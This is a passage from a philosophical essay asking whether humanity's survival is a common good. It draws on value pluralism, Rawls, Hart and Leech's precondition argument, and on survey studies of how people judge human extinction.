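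People are not equally exposed to the danger or equally responsible for it. Schell noted that only the United States and the Soviet Union had enough weapons to destroy the species, and held them chiefly responsible for the peril. A shared danger may also divide people if they have to compete for the means of surviving it, as passengers would on a ferry with too few lifeboats. *How to Live at the End of the World* raises the possibility that a shared catastrophe could change how people treat one another, but considers it likely that the new era will increase disparities.

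Shared danger is nevertheless the most promising basis for step 1 if "humanity" means everyone now alive, since it doesn't require a common faith or culture. It supports a duty to prevent catastrophes that would kill people, but it would not help much if humanity were dying out through childlessness, because nobody would be putting anyone else's life at risk.

### What states have declared

Governments have at least said that they have duties to humankind. In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. Under Article 3, present generations should strive to maintain and perpetuate humankind, with due respect for human dignity, and nobody may undermine the nature and form of human life. Member states cited the declaration in UNESCO's 2017 *Declaration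 of Ethical Principles in Relation to Climate Change*. The United Nations also cites it in eight principles meant to give its agencies a shared vocabulary and values concerning future generations.

The declaration is one of many such texts. Basson (2025) finds foundations for the rights of future generations in international instruments spanning nearly a century, the constitutions and laws of most states, the traditions of Indigenous peoples on every continent, and the doctrines of major religions. This is evidence that the idea of a duty to humankind is not confined to one culture, and it makes it harder to argue that humanity is merely a biological category that no one treats as a group.

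Article 3 is much weaker evidence that human beings have the relationship a common good requires. Governments adopted the text without their citizens taking part in the decision. A government also gives up very little by agreeing that people "should strive" for something, since the declaration is not a treaty and carries no penalty. Binding law exists on some of the dangers, but *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* finds that it usually covers them inadequately, often without clear means of enforcement. Vöneky (2019), in *The Public International Law Perspective on Evaluating Existential Risks (CCCR2018)*, also finds many gaps, though she argues that international law is and should be a basis for governing such risks.

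The declaration also gives little support to the rest of the survival argument. Article 3 requires respect for human dignity, so the member states evidently thought that some ways of surviving would be unacceptable. The article also does not base the duty on people's wanting humanity to survive. A declaration can either create a duty, as a promise does, or acknowledge one that people already had. The member states presumably believed that ending humankind was already impermissible before 1997. If they were acknowledging an older duty, something other than their agreement must explain it.

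### Schmitt's objection

Carl Schmitt would have distrusted declarations of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* describes him as a conservative German legal and political theorist who is often regarded as one of the most important critics of liberalism, but the value of whose work is controversial because of his active involvement with National Socialism. In *The Concept of the Political*, he adapted a saying of the French anarchist Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat".

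Schmitt was thinking particularly of wars fought in humanity's name. A state that claims to fight for humanity is still fighting another state, but it implies that its opponent is not part of humanity. The opponent then seems to be an enemy of the human race, with whom no one needs to negotiate. Schmitt thought this made the word "humanity" especially useful to empires. E. H. Carr made a related charge about the supposed common interest in peace.

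Appeals to survival could serve the same purpose. A government with nuclear weapons might tell other countries that, for humanity's sake, they must never acquire any, while keeping its own. It might sincerely believe this, and it might even be right that more nuclear powers would mean more danger, but the demand would still preserve its advantage.

But the abuse of a claim does not refute it. Fraudsters can collect money for hospitals that don't exist because real hospitals deserve support. A state that falsely claims to act for humanity likewise relies on its audience believing that acting for humanity is good. Schmitt's charge gives people a reason to check who is speaking, what the speaker gains and whether those who bear the burdens have agreed. John XXIII had a similar worry. He wanted a public authority with worldwide powers to serve the universal common good, but insisted that all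 nations consent to it, because he thought that if powerful countries imposed it by force, others would fear that it served "the interests of the few".

Another of Schmitt's arguments bears more directly on step 1. He thought that a political group defines itself by distinguishing friends from enemies, and that humanity as a whole has no enemy, at least on this planet. If he was right about politics, humanity cannot be a political group, but it could still have a common good. The ferry passengers have a common good without having an enemy, and so does a family whose house is on fire.

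### The dead and the unborn

Schell thought the relevant group included more than living people. He quoted Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who called society a partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn, because its aims take many generations to achieve. For example, the masons who laid the foundations of a medieval cathedral knew they would not see the spire, but it is natural to say that they shared a project with the masons who built it, whom they never met.

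Living people can prevent future people from being born, while future people can affect the living only, perhaps, by finishing or abandoning what they started. Generations overlap, so each has dealings with the next, but these ties don't automatically extend to distant generations. A man owes a good deal to his daughter, and she will owe a good deal to hers, but it doesn't follow that he owes anything to a descendant in the year 3000.

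Unborn people also pose a puzzle, because whether they belong to the group depends on whether it survives. If humanity continues, there will be people in the year 3000, and they will have benefited from its survival. If it ends before then, those people will never exist, and extinction will not have deprived any actual future person. A club does not have this problem, because the people who might join next year already exist and can be disappointed if it closes.

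Including other generations would strengthen one part of the survival argument and weaken another. If future people are members, survival over many centuries can be good for members of the group, which is difficult to show if only living people count. But step 2 would then be about the preferences of all generations. The unborn have no preferences yet, and some of the dead prayed for the world to end soon. People now alive might be a very small fraction of the group, so even if they all wanted humanity to survive, this would not show that almost all members did.

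A defender could avoid this problem by counting only living people as members and treating later generations as people the members care about. A couple expecting a baby can share an interest in its future without asking what the baby prefers. But then humanity's survival in the year 3000 is part of the common good only if it matters to the lives of people alive today, who will be dead by then.

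## Value pluralism and the search for a shared minimum

Even if humanity is the right kind of group, its members may value such different things that they have no good in common. Value pluralists think some of these differences are permanent, and that people would still have to choose between rival goods even if they all knew the facts and reasoned perfectly. A common good would then have to be something people need, or can at least accept, whichever goods they choose. Survival is an obvious candidate, since people who no longer exist cannot pursue any good.

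### What value pluralism claims

Value pluralism is the view that there are several ultimate values, which do not all reduce to one. Monists think there is only one. A monist who believes in happiness alone can still praise friendship and knowledge, but only because they make people happy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), almost everyone accepts that many things are valuable in everyday choices. Pluralists and monists disagree about whether a single value explains why all those things are valuable. Many pluralists think that people cannot always rank ultimate values, but James Griffin denied that this follows from pluralism.

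Pluralists often appeal to regret. A woman who gives up her place in an orchestra to nurse her father may be sure she chose rightly and still feel the loss of the music. If the two options differed only in the amount of happiness they offered, and she took the larger amount, it is hard to see what she has to regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that such regret can be rational. A pluralist can explain it by saying that the music was a different kind of good, which nursing her father did not replace. A monist might answer that she regrets only that she couldn't have both.

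The best-known pluralist is the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who described human goals in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* as "many, not all of them commensurable, and in perpetual rivalry with one another". Liberty conflicts with equality, and justice with generosity, and he thought no society could have all of them in full. He blamed much of history's political killing on the belief that all good things can finally be reconciled, because almost any sacrifice seems worth making to reach that harmony. He listed the happiness of future generations among the ideals people had killed for. People can want humanity to survive without believing in a final harmony, but Berlin's warning applies to anyone who would let survival override all other aims.

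In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar point about whole lives. He argued that there are many worthwhile ways of living, and that they call for different virtues, which nobody can have all at once. A nun in a silent order, for example, cannot also develop the virtues needed to raise a large family, but neither she nor a mother of five has made a mistake in living as she does.

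Value pluralism differs from relativism, though the two are easily confused. Pluralists think there is a lot to discuss when people's values differ. Berlin compared the relativist to someone who says he likes his coffee with milk, you like yours black, and there is nothing more to discuss. Berlin believed that only a small minority of people had ever demanded much individual liberty, but he still held that liberty was valuable for everyone. He also thought people can understand values they don't share, because human nature limits what anyone can intelligibly live for.

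The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin finds an ambiguity in his claim that values are objective. Sometimes he seems to have meant that human nature makes certain things good for people, and at other times only that people do in fact pursue them. On the second reading, any value that people pursued would count as objective, however cruel, and his position would be hard to distinguish from relativism. A defender of the survival argument has to avoid the same problem at step 4, which moves from what people want to what is good for them.

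Pluralism also differs from disagreement about values, because it is a claim about the values themselves. It could be true even if everyone had the same opinions. For example, a judge deciding whether to pardon a dying prisoner may be torn between mercy and justice even when nobody disagrees with her. A monist, meanwhile, can accept that people disagree about values and explain it by saying that some of them are wrong.

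### The small-improvement test

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Here, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. When neither option is better, philosophers test whether the two are equally good by improving one slightly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the test with an example from Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But few people torn between the two would think that a small pay rise settled the matter, so the careers were not equal to begin with.

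In general terms, call the options A and B, and call the improved version of the first A+. The argument then runs as follows.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because if they were, anything better than A would also be better than B.

The same test works on whole societies. In one possible future, most people live in farming villages with close families and slow change. In another, most live in enormous cities full of strangers, theatres and laboratories. Someone who cannot rank these futures probably still could not if the villages had slightly better dentistry.

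Some philosophers reject the conclusion. One of the two careers may be better, although nobody knows enough to tell which. Or the word "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. John Broome defends this second view, on which there is no fact about which career is better, just as there is no fact about whether some men with thinning hair are bald.

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang imagines a line of sculptors from the bad one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last,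 and thinks one small step along it could not suddenly make comparison with Mozart impossible. If she is right, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, though critics have challenged the argument.

According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, one thing is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits preferring either. If so, a survey in which almost everyone prefers survival would not show that survival is better than extinction, because people may share a preference that reason permits but does not require. For example, nearly every guest at a wedding might choose chocolate cake over lemon, even though reason permits choosing either.

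### What pluralism rules out and what it leaves

If people cannot always rank ultimate values against each other, the common good of humanity cannot depend on a single ranking of lives from best to worst. This counts against Aristotle's view if he meant that one kind of life, spent in philosophy, music and public affairs, is best for everyone. It also counts against defining the common good as total welfare, at least if the total is a single number. Adding a nun's welfare to her sister's would require a common unit for contemplation and family life. Berlin said that believing in such a scale treats moral decisions as something a slide rule could make.

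Pluralism is much easier to reconcile with common goods that consist of conditions for many ways of life. A public road serves both pilgrims and salesmen, and the council that builds it does not have to decide whose journey is more worthwhile. Rawls's common good is of this type, since it includes freedom of conscience, which helps people whatever they believe. So is that of Finnis, who thinks there are several basic human goods that no one can rank on a single scale.

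People can also agree that one option is better when it is better in some respect and worse in none. A hospital that cures the same patients with less pain has improved, whatever anyone thinks about the purpose of life. Chang sees exceptions even here, because the balance between goods can matter as well as the amount of each. For example, a joke that would add something to most speeches can ruin a eulogy.

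Berlin himself thought there were limits everyone should respect. He described rules so old and so widely accepted that keeping them has become part of what people mean by a normal human being. People break these rules when they torture prisoners, convict a man without a trial or order children to denounce their parents. He also held that, when values conflict, the first obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering. Several other philosophers have also looked for common ground in agreements about what to avoid.

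### Agreeing on evils

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denied that there is any highest good of the kind earlier moral philosophers had described. He thought happiness consists in moving from one desire to the next, and people desire different things. But nearly all of them fear violent death, so they can agree that peace is good and that they need a government strong enough to keep it. Hobbes later allowed, though, that pain can become so great that people count death among the good things.

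Unlike Hobbes, the twentieth-century political theorist Judith Shklar took the greatest evil to be "cruelty and the fear it inspires". As Kaufmann explains in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, she started from this evil, which everyone knows and would avoid if they could, rather than from an ideal of the highest good. A tyranny that kept all its subjects alive by terrorising them might satisfy Hobbes, but it is what Shklar wanted to prevent.

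Pluralism applies to evils as well as goods. An essay in Dissent points out that most people might agree about right and wrong but differ enormously in how they rank the vices. Someone who thinks of sin as an offence against God must consider pride worse than cruelty, because pride is a rejection of God. Berlin also doubted that all bad things are compatible, just as he doubted that all good things are. During an epidemic, for example, a government may be able to stop the infection from spreading only by keeping dying people from their families.

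In *Innocence and Experience* (1989), Stuart Hampshire listed several great evils without naming one as the worst. They included murder, enslavement, starvation, torture and friendlessness, and he thought people in every age had recognised them. He expected people to go on disagreeing about what makes a life good, and hoped they could settle their conflicts through procedures that let each side have its say. An unranked list is easier to accept than a single supreme evil because nobody has to agree about the order, but it is less useful when a government can prevent one of the evils only by allowing another.

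Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) begins with television pictures of people marching through Prague in 1989, carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer understood at once what they meant and felt that he could have marched with them, though he did not expect to share all their views on how a just society should distribute its goods. He called the morality that people recognise across cultures "thin". It includes prohibitions on murder, torture, oppression and tyranny. A "thick" morality is the full set of values and customs people live by in a particular place.

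Walzer thought people start with a thick morality, rather than building it on a thin one, and notice the thin morality they share with others only on special occasions, often during a crisis. The wish for humanity to survive may be thin in the same way. A Hindu priest in Varanasi and a trade unionist in Turin may both want humanity to continue, but each wants this as part of a larger view of what human life is for. Without the parts of those views that differ, both might lack any reason to want it.

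Agreement on evils gives some support to the survival argument. Any disaster that killed everyone would probably involve most of the evils on Hampshire's list, and anyone who wants to prevent murder and starvation has reason to prevent them on that scale. But the list covers only harms to people who exist, and extinction also means that no more people will exist. If humanity died out gently because nobody had children, people might suffer none of the listed evils except friendlessness. Someone who thinks this would still be a terrible outcome needs a reason that does not come from the list.

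### One principle, many reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how citizens with deeply different religions and philosophies could keep supporting the same principles of justice. He hoped for what he called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles, each for reasons from their own outlook. A Baptist may support freedom of religion because she thinks God wants only faith that is freely given, and an atheist may support it because he thinks people should make up their own minds.

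Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce. Two religious groups that are too weak to defeat each other may agree to tolerate each other, but either might start persecuting the other once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, both would go on supporting toleration even if one came to dominate, because each believes in it. The preference against extinction seems to pass this test easily, since few people want humanity to survive only because they are too weak to destroy it.

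In other respects the preference against extinction falls well short of Rawls's consensus. His citizens share principles about what they owe one another, which they can appeal to when they argue about taxes or schools. People who share only a wish for a certain outcome have much less to appeal to. If one country wants to ban a dangerous kind of experiment and another wants to regulate it, both may sincerely cite humanity's survival as their reason.

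Rawls began with the idea of citizens as free and equal, worked out what would be fair between them, and only then asked whether people with different outlooks could support the result. He did not derive his principles from what existing outlooks had in common, because he thought a conception of justice tailored to fit them would be political in the wrong way. The survival argument, by contrast, starts from what nearly everyone already wants and concludes that it is good. Rawls's account gives little support to that inference, since he used the consensus mainly to show that a just society could last. Another difficulty is that people's reasons for wanting the same thing may contradict each other.

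### Whatever you value, extinction ends it

Another way to find common ground is to ask what people need in order to pursue their values, whatever those are. H. L. A. Hart used this approach in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to describe what he called the minimum content of natural law. He began with five plain facts. People are easy to injure and roughly equal in strength, and they have limited concern for others, limited resources, and limited understanding and self-control. In these conditions, any group that wants to go on living together will need rules against violence, some form of property, and some way of dealing with people who break the rules.

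Hart took the aim of survival for granted, without trying to prove that people ought to survive, because he was asking how people can continue to live together. A suicide club would need different rules. He also thought the wish to live had a special place among human desires, since ideas such as danger, safety, harm and need would make little sense without it.

Hart's assumption that people want to survive was reasonable for his purpose, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether humanity's survival is good. He was also concerned with the survival of people who already live together, and he admitted that a society could meet his minimum while giving some of its members, such as slaves, no protection.

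In *Existential risk as common cause*, Leech (2018) generalizes the argument. He imagines someone who believes that only art makes life worth living. That person has a reason to care about the end of the world, because nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead. The same reasoning applies to almost any other value.

1. Some thing, such as art, is good in itself.
2. The extinction of life would destroy that thing and prevent any more of it in the future.
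3. So reducing the risk of extinction is good, if only to protect the conditions for that thing.

To show how widely the argument applies, Leech borrows a list of well over a hundred values from Caspar Oesterheld. It runs from abundance to wisdom and includes monogamy, punctuality, idolatry and greed. People who could not agree on any of these values would all still have a reason to want the world to continue.

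The second premise is about the extinction of life, but the survival argument is about human extinction. The difference matters for some values, such as nature, which is on Oesterheld's list, because many forests and whales would do better without people. One reader of the essay answers that the brightening sun will kill most plants and animals in 500 million to a billion years unless someone intervenes, perhaps by shading the Earth. This gives people who value nature a reason to want humans to survive, but it is a distant one and holds only if humans would do more good then than harm in the meantime.

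Leech wants to show that preventing the end of the world may be the most important thing for people to do, whatever they value. He is not very impressed by the weaker conclusion that extinction would be bad from many points of view. His stronger claim requires that extinction be fairly likely fairly soon and that people be able to do something about it. If both conditions hold, he argues, what one person could do for art in a lifetime, for example, is unlikely to outweigh all future art. He is 70 per cent confident in the argument and names many people who can ignore it.

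| Who can ignore the argument | Why |
|---|---|
| People almost certain that nobody can affect the risk | They think any effort would be wasted |
| Egoists | They care only about themselves |
| People who put those close to them first | Any number of strangers matters less to them |
| Nihilists | They think nothing is good or bad |
| People who honour values instead of promoting them | They have no duty to bring about more of what they value |
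| People who think life is bad or does more harm than good | They do not want to protect it |
| People who fear an enormous amount of future suffering | They have a worse outcome to prevent |
| People who keep probabilities out of moral decisions | The argument relies on weighing risks |
| People who want only enough of a good | More of it in the future does not matter to them |

Leech considered adding people who think that only existing people matter, but decided against it. He thought people with this view would probably have to act for the sake of those now alive if the chance of extinction within a lifetime were even about 1 per cent.

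The people on the list don't have to work on preventing extinction, but most of them can still want humanity to survive. A father who spends every spare hour with his children may still care whether the world ends after them. So the argument can still claim to bind almost everyone, even though a great many people put their own families first. It needs people to share an interest in survival, but before step 6 it doesn't require each of them to make survival a priority. The more serious exceptions are people who see nothing good in human life and people whose values do not depend on humanity's future.

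### Running the argument in reverse

Another reader of Leech's essay pointed out that extinction would also end everything bad. Replacing "art" with "cruelty" and "good" with "bad" turns the same argument into a reason to welcome extinction. Leech replied that few people's main value is the absence of some evil, whereas almost everyone values something on the list of goods. The reader answered that even more people object to evils such as suffering and injustice, and that they agree more about these than about goods, so the question is how much weight the goods and the evils each deserve.

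The more widely people agree that cruelty is the worst thing, the more people have a reason to want a world without it, and a world without people would contain no human cruelty. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to find common ground in shared evils. Shklar would have rejected this reasoning because she wanted people to live without fear, and removing them would not achieve that.

The reply to someone who thinks in totals must instead be that the good in human life outweighs the bad. Most people probably believe this, and they may be right. But the precondition argument seemed attractive because it let people with different values reach the same conclusion without weighing anything. Weighing music against torture requires some way of comparing them, and many pluralists deny that there is a single scale for this. Each person could still make the comparison in their own way and favour survival,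 but their agreement would then rest on many separate judgments that life is worth continuing, which the argument was meant to avoid.

The argument also depends on a particular attitude to value. Leech borrows Philip Pettit's distinction between promoting a value, which means making it more common or more likely, and honouring it, which means acting on it oneself. Someone who promotes honesty might tell one lie to prevent ten, which someone who honours it would refuse to do. Leech thinks that Kantians, Aristotelians and followers of some religions honour values, and that the argument has no force for them unless preventing extinction is itself a duty or a virtue. He doubts Theron Pummer's claim that any minimally plausible morality of this kind must include some promotion.

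Someone who honours promises keeps the ones she has made, but she doesn't make more just so that she can keep them. Similarly, someone who honours human life may think it monstrous to kill everyone, or to stand by while someone else did, without thinking that there must always be more people to respect. She would oppose a war that threatened the species, but might see nothing wrong if people freely chose to have no more children. The precondition argument would not change her mind. The version about cruelty would not either, because she refuses to be cruel but does not try to reduce the world's total cruelty by whatever means would work.

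### Needing something and valuing it

Even if everyone has a reason to protect the conditions for what they value, it does not follow that humanity's survival has final value, or value for its own sake. Everyone needs oxygen, but very few people live for the sake of it. Similarly, a composer and a football coach may both want humanity to continue only because music and football require it.

A common good need not have final value, however, and Finnis's dyke has none. If survival is a condition for every other good, it could belong to the common good in the same way, and its value would then depend on what it makes possible. On this argument, the composer would have no reason to want humanity to survive in a world where music had become impossible, nor would the coach in a world without games.

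Some goods don't require humanity to last very long. A woman who wants to learn Portuguese before she dies needs teachers, books and people to talk to, but she doesn't need them to exist a thousand years from now. The argument that people need humanity to survive, whatever they value, is strongest for those who want something to continue without end, such as a faith or a science. For many other people, it shows only that they need humanity to last about as long as they do.

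Two recent papers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, also look for a minimum that people with different values could share. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting from values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships, agency and the ability to make sense of one's life. It acknowledges that not everyone accepts even these, so it also aims to preserve the conditions that any moral community needs in order to deliberate and change. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) objects to basing the minimum on what people prefer, since large populations approve of bribery or of hitting children. It proposes competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness instead, arguing that almost any goal requires them, and compares them to Rawls's "primary goods", the things people need whatever else they want.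 A critic could reply that people who agree on these means may want them for terrible ends.

### When people no longer need the same means

Agreement on means may also be temporary. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, considers whether humanity is likely to converge on a shared idea of the good. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having, and many of their moral disputes turn out to be about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different effects.

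The essay argues that this agreement will probably break down as people become more powerful. Health and wealth are useful for many purposes, so people with different ultimate goals can all want more of them now. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants may both welcome a cure for malaria. But once people have as much health and wealth as they can use, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, and advanced technology will let them pursue it much more precisely. The first person might then aim for unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would see as a life with almost nothing of value in it.

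Forethought gives further reasons not to read too much into present agreement. People often conform because unusual moral views make it harder to get along with others. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

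How far this threatens the survival argument depends on whether survival is a means like the others. People can have so much wealth that more no longer helps them, but they always need to exist. However powerful they become, those who value pleasure and those who value satisfied desires will both need someone to be there to enjoy the result. In this respect, survival should remain a point of agreement for longer than health and wealth.

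Differences in people's ultimate aims may also matter less than they seem to. The essay puts more hope in bargaining than in agreement. If most people wanted a pleasant, fairly ordinary future and a minority wanted as much total welfare as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. The two groups could make this bargain without sharing any idea of the good, but both would have to exist at the time.

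But the beings who benefit would not have to be human. If pleasure is all that matters, a mind running on a computer might enjoy more of it than any person could, and Forethought expects that some people will eventually want to leave their bodies behind and redesign themselves. A philosopher who cares only about pleasure could welcome a future filled with such minds as the best thing that ever happened, while a grandmother who wants her village always to have children would think that humanity had died out. Both can say today that they want humanity to survive, because neither has had to choose between the two futures.

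## How many people want humanity to survive, and who does not

Step 2 of the survival argument is that almost everyone prefers that humanity not go extinct. This claim sounds so obvious that researchers were slow to check it. Pollsters had asked people how likely extinction was, but when Schubert, Caviola and Faber published *The Psychology of Existential Risk* in 2019, they knew of no earlier study of how bad ordinary people thought it would be.

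### What people say about extinction

Schubert and colleagues first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 (78 per cent) said it would. Most also felt strongly that it needs to be prevented, with an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse.

The researchers then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes. He thought the difference between the last two was much bigger, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and humanity might still have a very long future.

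In the adapted version, an unspecified catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people or all of them. Of 257 British participants, 213 (83 per cent) ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and everyone's death as the worst. The researchers asked those 213 whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and most people dying, or between most people dying and everyone dying. Only 50 (23 per cent) chose the second, which the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

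Other British participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody, and in another it killed zebras. In the third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future after anything short of extinction. In the fourth, they told participants that, unless everyone died, people would eventually live in a world without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans and part of it with 196 Oxford students. The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

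| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the altered versions raised the share, though the rise among Americans who read about sterility could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually think about the victims of a catastrophe and neglect what would have come later. They also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the plain version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

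Schell's distinction between mass death and extinction therefore matters for step 2, which is only about extinction. The sterility version separates the two best, since nobody dies in it. In that version, 83 per cent of participants in Britain and 92 per cent of the Americans ranked no catastrophe first and universal sterility last. This is probably the best evidence for step 2, although some participants may have been thinking mainly of the children they hoped to have.

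The preference may also depend on what people expect from the future. Among the Oxford students, 65 of the 99 who saw the plain version ranked no catastrophe first and everyone's death last, compared with 82 of the 97 who read about the utopia. Some in the first group may have doubted that the future would be worth having. In the other samples, though, which version people read made much less difference to the ranking.

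*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. In three of them, participants said whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 6% |
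| China, 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| US, 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

Many people chose a middle option when they had one, so the 22 per cent who said "not bad" in 2019 probably included few who would have welcomed extinction.

Americans in these studies thought extinction would be bad mainly because it would wipe out all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people it killed. Most had imagined a catastrophe with much suffering. They considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average considered even a painless one bad.

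The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another American sample ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

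Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. They then tried two exercises to change people's minds. Some Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, which lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Others took a short course in expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. Neither exercise led people to give extinction higher priority relative to other issues. These results count against step 6, that the shared preference is enough to guide what people do together. They don't count against step 2, because people can sincerely want humanity to survive and still put other things first.

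### How much the figures can bear

Small changes in wording can alter the answers. In the 2024 American sample of 251 people, 66 per cent said extinction would be bad. The whole sample then rated how bad it would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"), and 74 per cent gave a rating above 4. So at least 19 people who had not called extinction bad then rated it above the midpoint. The scale may have influenced them, since it had no option for people who thought extinction would be good.

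Calling an outcome bad also differs from preferring that it not happen. Some people who say extinction would be neither good nor bad may be indifferent to it. Others may think the gains and losses cancel out or cannot be compared, and still want humanity to survive. Still others may think that nothing is good or bad once nobody is left to mind. Only the indifferent clearly lack the preference in step 2.

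Even philosophers find such questions hard to word. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophers to take a survey of about fifty questions. One statement in it was that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. A reader objected that this could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with people. Someone who loves whales might think such a world would be good, but not better than one with people.

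The hundred-year limit also matters because extinction within a century would affect many people now alive, and their children and grandchildren, so people can want to avoid it without caring about the year 3000. In eight studies with 6,866 participants, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that only about 20 per cent showed concern for all possible future generations. Most people who prefer survival probably have a much shorter period in mind than philosophers do.

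Some people answer surveys without reading the questions. Coleman and colleagues recruited 202 people in China and removed 59 for failing an attention check, but a few careless people will pass any such check. If everyone thought extinction bad, but one participant in ten picked one of the three answers at random, about 3 per cent would appear to call extinction good. That is roughly half the share in the American samples. Only 12 people in one of those samples and 17 in the other chose "good", so the true share could be very small.

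Carelessness cannot explain the much larger group who said "neither". People answering at random would choose "good" just as often, but three or four times as many participants chose "neither" as chose "good". Roughly a quarter of participants seem to have meant it when they declined to call extinction bad.

The participants were volunteers from online panels, apart from the Oxford students and the people devoted to reducing existential risk. They do not represent their own countries exactly, let alone the world. It is a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one, that a herder in Chad or a grandmother in Kerala would answer the same way.

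No one appears to have asked people directly, in a worldwide survey, whether they want humanity to survive. Most polls measure how likely people think extinction is or how worried they are about it. Bailey's *Everybody loves a good apocalypse* reports an older survey in four English-speaking countries, in which about a quarter of people thought humanity likely to go extinct within a century. The polling company YouGov found in 2022 that 57 per cent of British adults wanted the government to have a plan for asteroid strikes, but people can want such a plan just because they don't want an asteroid to hit them. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 per cent of American liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives are now concerned that AI could end humanity, but those who aren't concerned may think it won't happen or may not care if it does.

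Surveys that cover more countries tend to be about other subjects. Hironuma and Kobayashi (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about moral principles of fairness between generations, but people may have firm views about what each generation owes the next without having considered whether humanity should continue. ORI's *The End of the World*, funded by the US National Science Foundation until 2028, will include nationally representative surveys about extinction itself. According to its description, the project is the first systematic study of the subject, and some people may be indifferent to extinction or even in favour of it.

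The existing figures show that few people want humanity to end. They give weaker support to the claim that almost everyone wants it to continue, because some people express neither preference.

### People who look forward to the end of the world

Many religious people believe that the end of the world will be good, which seems to make them an exception to step 2. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans, who were Christians of several denominations, Jews, Muslims or people with no religion. About a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. The survey also measured whether they thought the end would ultimately be good or bad. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see the end more positively than others did, while people with no religion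 did not see it positively. These comparisons between groups don't show what share of people would welcome the end.

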